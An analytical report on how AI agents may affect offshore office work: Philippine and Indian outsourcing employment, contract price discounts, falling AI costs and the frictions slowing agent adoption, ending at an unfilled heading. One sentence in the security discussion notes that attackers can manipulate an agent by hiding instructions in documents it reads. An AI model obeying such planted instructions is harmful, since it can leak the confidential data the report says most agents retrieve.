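In July 2026 the wider Philippine trade association, IBPAP, lowered its employment forecast for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, gave AI as one reason, and many reports presented the cut as a sign of AI's effect. Madrid also blamed slower decisions by clients and competition from countries such as South Africa, Egypt and Colombia, according to *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (Cruz, 2026).

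The old target was always ambitious. SunStar reported in 2022 that the target assumed growth of 8.5 per cent a year. The economist JC Punongbayan calculates in The Straits Times that by 2025 the industry needed to grow 9.6 per cent a year to reach it. Actual growth was 3.7 per cent. Reaching the new upper figure would require about 4 per cent a year.

The 2.5 million target also appears to have been an optimistic scenario. *Call centers seen to generate additional 1 million new jobs by 2028* (Talavera, 2022) describes three scenarios for contact centres, which employ nearly nine-tenths of the industry's workers.

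| Contact centre jobs | 2028 |
|---|---|
| High scenario, 2022 | 2.3 million |
| Middle scenario, 2022 | about 1.9 million |
| Low scenario, 2022 | about 1.6 million |
| Implied by IBPAP's new upper figure | about 1.9 million |
| Implied by IBPAP's new lower figure | about 1.65 million |

*The last two rows assume that contact centres keep their 89 per cent share of the industry.*

The new best case is therefore close to the old middle case, and contact centres had passed the old low case by 2024. The head of the contact centre association said in 2022 that the plan was "meant to inspire, galvanize, and rally". In June 2026, a month before IBPAP's cut, the association still said it was on track for 2.3 million. Reaching that figure would have required growth of 11 per cent a year, but the association's own forecast for 2026 was under 3 per cent.

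IBPAP had made a similar cut before generative AI arrived. In November 2019 it lowered its 2022 employment target from 1.8 million to at most 1.57 million, according to GMA News' *IT-BPM industry slashes growth forecast*. That was a 13 per cent reduction, compared with 14 per cent this time. *IT-BPM group cuts growth targets amid challenges* (Desiderio, 2019) lists automation among the reasons, along with regulation and a shortage of skilled workers. A year later IBPAP cut the 2022 forecast again, to 1.43 million, according to the Inquirer's *Revenue, employment forecasts for BPO sector lowered anew*. The industry had passed that level by 2021, according to IBPAP's figures, so the second cut was too large.

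In the lower scenario for 2028, employment falls from 1.89 to 1.85 million while revenue rises to $43.3 billion, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). Revenue per worker would be about 10 per cent higher than in 2025. This would be a real change, because the Philippine industry has nearly always needed more people to earn more money. But the scenario also allows for bad policy, poor infrastructure and a lack of talent, so even if employment did fall to 1.85 million, that would not prove that AI was the cause.

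In Zapanta's *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift*, Madrid, who speaks for the employers, says of AI's effect that the industry has "not really seen it scale yet." He also says that member companies have found other work for the entry-level staff affected by AI trials. But a company that finds new work for its current staff may still hire fewer people next year.

### Indian IT companies and captive centres

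India's biggest IT companies stopped adding staff before AI agents could do much of their work. TCS, Infosys and Wipro together had about 64,000 fewer employees in March 2024 than a year earlier, according to their annual results. They had hired heavily during the pandemic, when clients rushed to move their business online, and then stopped replacing many of the people who left.

The pandemic's extra hiring is a weaker explanation for the more recent falls, because its effects should mostly have faded by then. TCS lost 11,151 employees between September and December 2025, about 1.9 per cent of its workforce, Storyboard18 reports. It was the second quarterly fall in a row and left the company with 582,163 employees. Krithivasan now argues that clients who save money through AI will spend it on new projects. If they do, TCS's headcount should eventually recover, unless AI also does most of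 the work on those projects.

A supplier's headcount can also fall because a client has moved the work to a centre the client owns, known as a captive centre. These centres have grown quickly. Nasscom counted about 1.9 million people working in captive centres in India in 2023–24, roughly a third of the industry's workforce. Total employment in India's outsourcing industry could therefore keep rising while its best-known companies shrank.

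The Philippines has far fewer captive centres, around 160. Manila Bulletin (2026) reports that Madrid expected the industry's growth in 2026 to depend on them. *The Philippine Paradox* credits them with more than 20,000 jobs so far, too few to account for much of the industry's past growth there.

AI may be encouraging this shift. A company that needs 50 people and some software instead of 500 people has less reason to pay a supplier to recruit and manage them. If it moved the work to its own captive centre, the supplier would lose 500 jobs, of which AI had eliminated 450 and 50 had moved to the captive centre. Separating the two effects would require headcounts from both the supplier and the captive centre.

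### Young workers and people who leave

Call centres can shrink without layoffs by not replacing everyone who leaves. Between 30 and 45 per cent of the staff in American contact centres leave each year, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026). If a centre with 100 workers loses 30 and hires 25, its workforce falls by 5 per cent, and five fewer applicants get jobs. The effects of AI should therefore appear in hiring before they appear in layoffs.

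Hiring for customer service looks weak in the United States. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that customer service job postings are about 10 per cent below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for all jobs are above theirs. Customer service pay has also stagnated since May 2025. A shortage of applicants would tend to raise pay, so employers probably want fewer workers.

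American payroll records show a similar pattern among young people. According to The Straits Times, a Stanford study from August 2026, using data up to June, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had lagged in jobs exposed to AI compared with less exposed jobs, mostly because employers hired fewer of them. A year earlier, Stanford economists had found a relative decline of 13 per cent for this age group in the most exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm.

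If a bank is losing customers and hires fewer young people for every job, comparing jobs that are exposed to AI with unexposed jobs at the same bank removes this effect. The comparison can't remove the effect of changes to only the exposed jobs, such as moving them to India or correcting for overhiring of programmers in 2021. The 2026 study describes its results as early indicators and doesn't claim that AI caused the gap.

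Studies of the whole workforce have found less effect from AI. In June 2026, Yale's Budget Lab reported no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment, and the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited. Both findings are compatible with Stanford's, because 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed jobs are a small part of the labour force and older workers could be doing well.

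People who leave call centres rarely move up. Revelio found that in middle-income countries, only 10.8 per cent of those who change jobs get into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half take other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less money. Liu and Trefler found a similar pattern among American workers exposed to service imports. Call centres have also been one of the main ways for young people in poorer countries to get a first office job, so a slowdown in hiring will hurt people who are not counted as displaced workers.

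### Telling AI apart from other causes

Each rival explanation for the fall in call centre jobs predicts something different.

| Possible cause | What it should produce | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Fewer workers for the same number of customer contacts, especially simple ones | Call centres fell behind other office work after ChatGPT's launch |
| Weak demand | Similar falls in other office work, then a recovery | Other office work in middle-income countries kept growing |
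| Overhiring in the pandemic | A fall back to the earlier trend, then stability | The global decline is getting steeper |
| US trade policy | Fewer jobs abroad and more in the United States | US customer service jobs fell as well |
| Competition between countries | Winners and losers, with a stable world total | The world total fell |

The best evidence that AI has reduced call centre employment is Revelio's comparison with other office work. In middle-income countries, call centre employment moved in step with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT was released, then diverged. A general slump would have hurt both. But the comparison can't separate the effect of AI agents from that of other things that reduce calls, such as better apps and websites. Annual declines also began a little early for agents to be the cause, in the second half of 2024, when few companies had given them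 much work. In October 2025, only a fifth of the customer service leaders Gartner surveyed had cut staff because of AI.

AI tools that help human workers could account for the whole decline. The early assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied cut the labour needed for each issue by about 13 per cent. If every call centre in the world had adopted it and customers had asked for no more help than before, employment would have fallen by 13 per cent, more than twice the actual fall.

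Headcount probably understates how much labour companies are saving, though. If demand for customer service had grown by 3 per cent a year since the peak, a 5.3 per cent drop in staff would mean about 12 per cent less labour per contact. Cavell forecasts 16.8 million human agents worldwide in 2029, more than today, but estimates that there would have been another 1.9 million without automation. Revelio's count shows the total already falling, so Cavell's forecast may prove too high.

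Better data could settle much of this. If suppliers published the number of contacts they handled alongside their headcount, the figures would show whether each worker was handling more. Separate figures for each client's industry would help isolate the effect of trade policy, because the FCC's proposed limits cover only phone, cable and satellite TV companies. If fear of those rules is slowing growth in Manila, jobs serving American phone companies should be growing more slowly than jobs serving British or Australian ones, whereas work for the British and Australian companies should be slowing too if AI is the cause.

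## Contract prices and the claim of a rapid price collapse

Prices could fall suddenly even if jobs disappear slowly, so contracts are separate evidence from headcounts. A client who can credibly threaten to replace a supplier with an AI agent may get a large discount while the same people keep doing the work.

### The claim

The idea that office work is about to become very cheap shook the stock market in February 2026. That month Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028 in which American unemployment has passed 10 per cent and share prices are 38 per cent below their peak. Citrini calls this "a scenario, not a prediction", but investors sold Indian IT shares anyway. The sector's index fell by as much as 5.3 per cent on 24 February, according to Slashdot's *The AI Case Against Indian IT Ignores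 What Indian IT Actually Does*. ThePrint put the index's fall since the start of the month at about 21 per cent, most of which came before the memo.

Citrini argues that clients hired Indian programmers because they cost a fraction of what Americans did. Once an AI coding agent costs little more than the electricity it uses, the argument goes, that advantage is gone, and clients cancel their contracts with TCS, Infosys and Wipro in growing numbers through 2027.

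In the memo, clients who stay with their vendors also pay less. A procurement manager tells a software vendor that AI engineers could replace its product, then renews at a 30 per cent discount. This is the most persuasive part of the memo, because prices fall before any work has moved.

The replies mostly attacked the premises. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, accused Citrini of ignoring basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). According to Slashdot, the publication India Dispatch argued that the picture of Indian IT as cheap labour was about 15 years out of date.

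The cost reduction in Citrini's own example is also smaller than its language suggests. The example company used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its total spending falls from $105 million to $90 million, or 14 per cent. Half of what it saves on staff goes to AI vendors, which is hard to reconcile with AI at the price of electricity.

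### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The best support for a rapid price collapse is the falling price of AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) has fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

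The cost of matching a score falls fastest right after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is down to 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies charge a premium until competitors catch up. Other methods give very different answers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about threefold a year, which would already be extraordinary for anything a company buys, to a thousandfold.

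Buyers rarely see their bills fall like this. Roodman and Bye track the price of a fixed level of performance, but a firm that could run last year's model for almost nothing often buys this year's instead. Agents also use more tokens, the chunks of text that models process and vendors bill for. In March 2026, Gartner (2026) estimated that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as chatbots. If the price of a token falls to a tenth but a task needs 30 times as many, the task costs three times as much.

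Gartner's forecast for computing costs looks cautious beside Epoch's estimate, but the two measure different things. Gartner expects the cost of running a model of a fixed, very large size to fall by over 90 per cent between 2025 and 2030, which could be as little as 1.6-fold a year. Fixing the size excludes much of the decline Epoch measures, which comes from small models becoming able to do what only large ones could. Gartner also expects AI companies to keep some of the saving. In August, Gartner (2026) predicted that the computing cost of each agentic workflow would increase more than fivefold through 2028.

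So the cost of using AI could fall sharply for copying figures from invoices, which cheap models already do well, and rise for work that only the newest agents can manage. Prices so far may also have fallen faster than AI companies' costs because, as Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, investors have been covering the companies' losses.

### What offshoring did to prices

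Offshoring also began with a huge cost gap, and clients saved only part of it. Where the wage gap was 75 per cent, the 40 per cent saving that India's software association promised was a little over half of that gap. Some of the rest went to the supplier's overheads and profit, and more went to the client's own coordination costs.

After that first drop, an hour of Indian work doesn't seem to have become any cheaper. Suppliers negotiate rates privately, but dividing the industry's export revenue by its number of employees gives a rough idea of the trend.

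| Year | Indian IT exports | Staff | Exports per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | $4.0 billion | 285,000 | $14,000 |
| 2009–10 | about $50 billion | 2.30 million | $22,000 |
| 2024–25 | about $205 billion | 5.8 million | $35,000 |

Exports per worker rose by about 150 per cent over 25 years, while American consumer prices rose by just under 90 per cent, which does not look like a collapse in hourly rates. The measure is crude, because the staff totals include people who served Indian customers and the first export figure may leave out some back-office work. Suppliers also moved into better-paid kinds of work, which would raise the average even if the rate for each kind stayed the same. But most of the work moved from clients' offices to India over this period, which should have lowered the average.

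Rising wages were one reason. Average pay in Philippine call centres rose by two-thirds in the six years to 2010, and suppliers had to recover the increase from clients. Suppliers of AI agents don't have this problem, because the cost of providing the same capability keeps falling after the client has signed.

The price of a finished job can fall without any cut in hourly rates if the job takes fewer hours. Even before AI, suppliers typically cut their prices by 15 to 25 per cent when a contract came up for renewal. If contracts lasted five years, the price of the same work fell by an average of 3 to 6 per cent a year. The industry grew throughout because clients kept sending it more work.

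### Discounts since AI agents arrived

Renewal discounts are now larger. The investment bank Nomura estimates that AI-related savings for clients have reached 25 to 40 per cent, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). The biggest savings are in writing and maintaining applications and in running clients' computer systems. Nomura expects lower prices to reduce Indian IT revenue by 3 to 4 per cent in the fiscal year ending in March 2027.

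A discount of 25 to 40 per cent and a revenue loss of 3 to 4 per cent sound contradictory, but most contracts don't come up for renewal in any one year. Suppose a fifth of them do. The discounts are 10 to 15 percentage points deeper than before, so the additional loss is

0.2 × 10 = 2 per cent to 0.2 × 15 = 3 per cent

of revenue. That is slightly below Nomura's estimate. Shorter contracts could explain the difference, since renewing a quarter of them each year would give 2.5 to 3.75 per cent. So could contracts that bill by the hour, where the client pays less as soon as the work takes less time. The brokerage Kotak Institutional Equities points to lower effort on these contracts, according to *IT Sector Growth Muted in Q2FY27* (2026).

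Discounts of 25 to 40 per cent on a five-year cycle lower the price of a given job by about 6 to 10 per cent a year, just under double the rate before AI. By comparison, a 13-fold annual fall is a drop of 92 per cent a year.

Other evidence on the size of the discounts is consistent with this. Sandeep Kalra, who runs the mid-sized supplier Persistent Systems, told Reuters that clients wanted the same work for 25 to 30 per cent less (Tuoi Tre News, *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts*, 2026). Cognizant said it had used AI to rebuild the transport management system of Odyssey, a logistics company, at a net saving of 37 per cent over the usual approach (webindia123, *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services*, 2026). A typical job would probably save less, because this is a single project that Cognizant chose to tell investors about, and rebuilding an existing system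 suits agents unusually well.

Analysts disagree about when the pressure on revenue will ease. Nomura thinks this could start within two or three quarters, because a large part of the business has already been through one round of cuts. Kotak expects revenue losses of 3 to 3.5 per cent a year until March 2028, according to Amar Ujala's *मुनाफे की जगह नुकसान* (2026). Systematix, another brokerage, found the pressure broadly stable in the September quarter but thought better models could make it worse. CLSA does not expect new AI work to outweigh the losses until the 2030 fiscal year, according to webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026).

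Nomura relies partly on statements from TCS, Infosys and Cognizant, which would all like investors to believe the worst is over. Prices could also be cut again. A client who renewed in early 2026 got a price based on what agents could do then, and will have a stronger case for a lower price at the next renewal if agents can do more.

### Who keeps the saving

A supplier that uses AI to cut its costs can lower its price or keep the savings. Clients currently seem to be getting most of them. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that operating margins at India's largest IT companies held steady or rose between July and September 2026. TCS's margin stayed at 24 per cent of revenue and Infosys's at 21 per cent, while HCLTech's rose 1.3 percentage points to 18.2 per cent.

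A supplier can keep a steady margin while passing most or all of its savings on to clients. Take a supplier with $100 of revenue, $76 of costs and a 24 per cent margin. If it cuts its price by $4 and still has a 24 per cent margin, its costs have fallen by only $3.04, so the client has gained more than the supplier saved. Actual margins also depend on pay rises, exchange rates and changes in the work. Kotak credits cost control and a weaker rupee for part of the industry's resilience, which suggests that margins would otherwise have been lower. The rise in HCLTech's margin indicates that some companies are keeping a share of the savings.

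Suppliers kept much more around 2000, when Indian IT companies' profits were slightly larger than their wage bills. Clients were competing for scarce programmers then, but now suppliers are short of clients. Jimit Arora, chief executive of the research firm Everest Group, told Reuters that it was "a desperate market for the service providers".

New kinds of contract affect how quickly savings reach clients. TCS says about 80 per cent of its contracts for finance, personnel and similar services now base fees on results instead of hours. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the share had doubled since late 2023. Suppose a client pays $1 for each invoice processed, and the supplier automates the job and saves 20 cents on each one. The supplier can keep the 20 cents until the contract ends. Under hourly billing, the client would benefit immediately, but the supplier would have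 little reason to look for the saving.

Fees based on results should therefore speed up automation and delay the fall in price. Shorter contracts, which executives attribute to uncertainty about AI, work against that delay. Some contracts also give the client a share of the savings from AI. Cognizant's deal with Daimler Truck splits those savings between the two companies, and HCLTech agreed to manage cloud systems for the German utility E.ON free for the first year, according to people familiar with the terms. E.ON's later payments depend on efficiency gains and specific results.

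Smaller suppliers are adding to the pressure. Clients used to want proof that a supplier could put thousands of people on a job, but that matters less when agents do part of the work. In the quarter from April to June 2026, revenue rose by 16 per cent at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, both mid-sized firms, while the four largest Indian companies grew by 1 to 3 per cent. Some of the slow growth at the big companies is therefore due to business lost to rivals, and attributing all of it to falling prices would overstate how far prices have fallen.

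### A $100 contract

Cheaper AI has less effect on a contract than its own price suggests, because AI replaces only one of the things the client is paying for. Take an invented contract that costs the client $100. Of that, $50 pays for labour and $50 for everything else, including managers, offices, security, sales and profit. AI takes over 60 per cent of the labour at a tenth of the cost. The supplier still spends $20 on people and now spends $3 on AI, so the cost of the contract falls to

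$20 + $3 + $50 = $73.

A 27 per cent saving is near the bottom of Nomura's range. If AI became another 13 times cheaper, which would take a year at Epoch's rate, the $3 would fall to 23 cents and the contract would cost $70.23. That would save the client another $2.77, and free AI would save only 23 cents more.

The contract can't get below $70 unless something else changes. Better models could take over more of the labour, and the other $50 could shrink because a supplier with fewer staff needs fewer managers, desks and recruiters. The last two rows of the table assume that half of those other costs fall in proportion to the remaining labour.

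| Situation | Labour | AI | Other costs and profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50 | $0 | $50 | $100 |
| AI does 60% of the labour | $20 | $3 | $50 | $73 |
| The same, with AI 13 times cheaper | $20 | $0.23 | $50 | $70.23 |
| AI does 90% of the labour | $5 | $4.50 | $50 | $59.50 |
| The same, with half of other costs shrinking | $5 | $4.50 | $27.50 | $37 |
| The same, with AI 13 times cheaper | $5 | $0.35 | $27.50 | $32.85 |

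A fall from $100 to $37 would be a collapse. Nearly all of it would come from agents doing work without people and from dismantling the organisation around those people. The price of AI would contribute very little, so the share of work that agents finish unaided is a better early sign of a collapse than the price of tokens.

Clients can also avoid the floor by dropping the supplier. A company that runs an agent itself no longer pays for the supplier's sales team or profit, though it has to set up the agent and check its work. Industry executives told Reuters that they are already losing some business this way. Work that leaves a supplier doesn't show up as a renewal discount, so Nomura's figure of 25 to 40 per cent could understate how far the cost of some jobs has fallen. This could apply to work like GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot software, which one engineer mostly did with AI.

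Citrini's scenario depends on this becoming normal by 2027. The large suppliers would then lose revenue quickly, whatever discounts they offered. So far, the four biggest Indian companies are still growing slightly.

### The price of settling a customer's problem

Customer service is the one kind of office work where some AI vendors charge by the finished job. In 2023 Intercom, which makes customer service software, began charging 99 cents per resolution for its Fin agent. Salesforce launched Agentforce in 2024 at $2 per conversation. These were opening list prices, and large customers negotiate. The two prices also cover different units. If an agent resolves only half of its conversations, $2 per conversation works out to $4 per resolution, not counting what the company pays people to handle the other half.

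Offshore prices are harder to find, but the Philippine industry's revenue allows an estimate. IBPAP's figures imply that suppliers took in about $21,000 per worker in 2025. A worker who settles four problems an hour for 1,700 hours a year handles 6,800, which comes to about $3.10 each. At eight an hour the cost is about $1.50, and at two an hour it is over $6. (The number of problems per hour is an assumption, and the revenue includes some back-office work.)

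This estimate includes the supplier's overheads and profit. Clark notes in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* that figures below $3 for offshore staff often count only labour, leaving out management, training, quality checks and staff turnover. Companies make the same mistake when they treat a vendor's 99 cents per resolution as the full cost of an AI agent, because someone has to connect it to the company's records, monitor it and take over when it fails. If that work costs $500,000 a year, it adds 50 cents per resolution for a company with a million resolutions a year, but $5 for one with 100,000. The agent could therefore be much cheaper than staff in Manila for a large bank but more expensive for a small retailer.

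Gartner predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost over $3 per resolution, more than many offshore human agents. It expects this because data centres are getting more expensive, AI vendors will have to stop subsidising growth and make a profit, and companies will give AI harder problems that use more tokens and need expensive specialists.

Whether this is plausible depends on how much of today's charge pays for computing. If computing accounts for 50 cents of a 99-cent charge, the fivefold increase that Gartner expects for agentic workflows would add $2 and bring the charge to about $3. If it accounts for only 10 cents, the same increase would add 40 cents and the charge would stay below $1.40. Gartner's press release doesn't include this breakdown.

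The average could also pass $3 without any type of problem becoming more expensive to resolve. If AI settles simple problems for 50 cents and difficult ones for $5, the average is 95 cents when a tenth of its work is difficult and $2.75 when half is. The company would be paying more per resolution because its agent had become able to handle more of the difficult problems. It would be misleading to compare that average with the cost of offshore staff who mostly answer simple questions.

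Matt Nalley of Magellan Solutions, an outsourcing company, made a related objection to Clark. He expects AI to remain almost always cheaper than a person for simple, repetitive problems, even if complex or emotional ones still need people. This is a notable concession, since he sells human labour. Epoch's evidence supports him, since the cost of matching a score that models first reached two years ago is still falling by a factor of 4.7 a year.

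Alasdair Miller of Sabio, a customer service technology company, blames the way vendors charge. In Customer Service Manager's *Gartner’s AI Cost Prediction Is Wrong*, he argues that a vendor paid by consumption earns more when an agent wastes tokens, so it has no reason to make the agent efficient. On one large telecoms contract, Sabio instead charges a fee for each completed interaction, plus a bonus when the customer doesn't have to come back. Miller is advertising Sabio's own contracts, and charging by result doesn't lower the price of computing. But it makes the vendor pay for wasted tokens, and the bonus discourages the vendor from counting a customer who gave up as a problem solved.

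Gartner's forecast of $3 per resolution is best read as a warning about complex cases and small deployments. For simple questions at large companies, AI will probably still cost less than offshore staff in 2030. Even if Gartner is right about the average, AI agents would still cost less than workers in rich countries. An American representative who earns $20 an hour and resolves four problems an hour costs $5 per resolution in wages alone. At $3 per resolution, a company would have good reason to automate its call centre in Texas but much less reason to automate the one in Manila.

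## Which offshoring frictions carry over to AI agents, and an estimate of speed

The cost of office work will depend mostly on how much of it agents can finish without people and how soon firms let them. Some of the frictions that slowed offshoring barely affect agents, but others are as large as they were for offshore staff.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on what holds agents back inside companies. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed people working on 86 agents in use or in pilots. The models are now out of date, and many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks. But most of the obstacles in the paper have as much to do with the companies as with the models.

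### Frictions that remain

Firms still have to write down how they work. In 16 of the 20 cases covered by interviews, developers had fixed the sequence of steps in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approval requests always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. Somebody had to know that order and write it down, much as a bank did before it sent a process to Bangalore. People also wrote the instructions for 79 per cent of the surveyed agents, though often with an AI model's help. The longest instructions, some over 10,000 tokens, were typically for agents that deal with outside customers.

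People also still have to check the work. Pan and colleagues found that 68 per cent of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that 74 per cent of teams relied on people to judge the results. Programming is easier to check because tests catch many errors immediately. A team whose agent handles insurance may learn of a mistake only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

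Good design can reduce checking. Some teams use a second model to score each answer, then send the doubtful ones to an expert and check a random sample of the rest. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes measuring how much human review a system needs to reach a chosen level of reliability, and finds that systems with similar unaided performance can need different amounts. In the adoption rule, two agents can therefore have the same chance of a usable result, p, but different checking costs, v, so a buyer who compares only success rates could choose the more expensive one.

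Companies' willingness to skip human review is hard to measure. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 75 per cent of companies using autonomous agents in a July survey either let them make some changes to live systems on automated checks alone or planned to within a year. In the August survey, the figure was 56 per cent. Companies are unlikely to have changed their practices that much in a month, so part of the drop probably reflects differences in who answered. Both figures also include companies that only planned to allow such changes. Still, neither survey suggests that human review is about to disappear. The client's liability for an agent's mistakes also limits how far companies can reduce review.

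Old computer systems may have been a bigger obstacle for agents than for offshore staff. A clerk in Manila could log in to the same ageing program as a clerk in Ohio, but an agent often needed a special connection that security staff had to approve. In five of the 20 cases, old systems and their security rules limited what the agent could do or where the company could use it. This friction should shrink as agents get better at using the same screens as human staff.

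Reorganising work also still takes effort and goodwill. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that Adobe, Salesforce and two other companies got more from a few targeted agents than from many, and needed business teams willing to redesign their work. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), based on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that nearly three-quarters of the companies gaining most from AI had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. McKinsey sells advice on redesigning workflows, and successful companies may simply be better at both redesigning work and using AI.

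Staff may not have started to resist AI seriously. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, who expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years. Employees expected it to add 0.5 per cent. People who expect AI to add jobs have little reason to obstruct it, but that could change if the executives are right.

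### Frictions that shrink

Recruiting, training and staff turnover limited how fast offshore suppliers could grow, but once a firm has set up an AI agent, only cost limits how many copies it can run. About a fifth of McKinsey's survey respondents said operating costs had already constrained their use of AI.

Time zones matter less too. Most agents in Pan and colleagues' survey were allowed minutes or longer to respond, and the teams interviewed said their agents were still about ten times faster than people. But an agent that stops every ten steps for approval may wait overnight if the approver has gone home.

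Start-up costs also fall when many firms share an agent, though each firm still has to fit it to its own records. Li and colleagues argue that sharing makes higher-quality systems affordable, and that firms which adopt them automate most of the targeted task. They also use economies of scale to explain why automation has come first to large firms and standardised tasks.

### New frictions

An agent's mistake can repeat in every copy. Suppose 100 clerks process 10,000 invoices a day and a discount rule applies to one invoice in 20. A clerk who misunderstands the rule gets about five invoices wrong a day, while an agent doing all the work with the same misunderstanding gets 500 wrong. The agent's mistake is easier to catch, because a random check of 50 of the day's invoices has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of its errors, compared with about 2.5 per cent for the clerk's. One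 corrected instruction then fixes every copy. The damage depends on how soon somebody checks and whether they recognise the error.

Security is a partly new problem. Some offshore workers stole data, as AT&T found, but an attacker can also manipulate an agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69 per cent of agents retrieved confidential data. Teams often protected themselves by limiting what an agent could do, for example by letting it read records but not change them. This is safe, but it rules out tasks such as issuing refunds.

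AI companies also replace their models often, and a better model can break a working process because the instructions and tests a team built around the old one may not suit it. One interviewed team kept running old models alongside new ones for this reason. Offshoring clients had a similar problem when trained staff left, but rarely was a whole team replaced at once by more capable people who had never been briefed.

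### Agents in use and in pilots

Large companies are moving agents out of pilots, but smaller ones are not. McKinsey's respondents described their organisations' use of agents in May and June 2026 as follows.

| Stage of agent use | Revenue of $1 billion or more | Smaller organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling in at least one function | 40% | 22% |
| Piloting or experimenting | 33% | 37% |
| Not using agents | 27% | 41% |

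A year earlier, 27 per cent of the large organisations were scaling agents, and the share of smaller ones was about the same as now. Far fewer organisations are scaling agents within any one function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives McKinsey's figures across organisations of all sizes: 10 per cent are scaling agents in software engineering, 9 per cent in service operations and 5 per cent in strategy and corporate finance.

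The US Census Bureau's figures cover all kinds of AI, not just agents. The share of businesses reporting that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent by late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, which immediately raised the figure. By this broader measure, use rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the survey ending in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Willison (2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*) calculated from the Bureau's data that use reached 40.7 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees.

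Use inside these firms is often light. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but that executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes American workers' use as "widespread but shallow", because in most occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers use it.

So far AI's effects on employment are small overall but visible in some firms. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported no effect on jobs over the previous three years. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.0 per cent of businesses said AI had reduced their employment and 2.3 per cent said it had increased it.

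Danish payroll records are less reassuring. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, these firms had fallen 11 per cent further behind their trend than firms without AI. The whole gap came from lower hiring, not layoffs, at adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. This seems at odds with McKinsey's finding that large firms are ahead. One explanation is that a large firm counts as an adopter as soon as one department uses AI, so an effect on its total employment takes longer to show.

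### Why the comparison could mislead

Agents improve much faster than any offshore workforce did, so a firm that rejects one has good reason to try again a year later. They can also help remove the frictions that slow their adoption. The quick rewrite of Bun suggests that old systems could become much cheaper to replace. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because coding agents let them build it themselves. An agent could also read years of correspondence and draft a manual for work that was never documented. Offshore teams documented their clients' work too, but more slowly than an agent could.

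New companies may not have to reorganise at all, because a firm that starts with agents has no existing department to protect. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger firms. If new firms that use agents win customers from older ones, agents can spread through an industry even while most established companies change slowly.

The offshoring growth rate (r = 0.25) may be misleading because it comes from the growth of India's workforce, so it partly reflects how fast suppliers could hire and train people. Agents remove most of that limit, which is the best reason to expect them to spread faster than offshoring did, even if clients are as cautious as ever.

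Going too far in that direction would be risky, because employers' own forecasts of job cuts have been too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14 per cent said it had. The results were similar among the 552 people who answered in both years. The share reporting any contribution from AI to operating profit stayed at about 37 per cent, even as more organisations used agents.

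Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which would make AI better suited to writing code with good tests than to advising a client about tax. Their view leaves room for large effects, since Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They also think bottlenecks can be removed, and want to study how institutions can do this.

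### What automating all remote work would be worth

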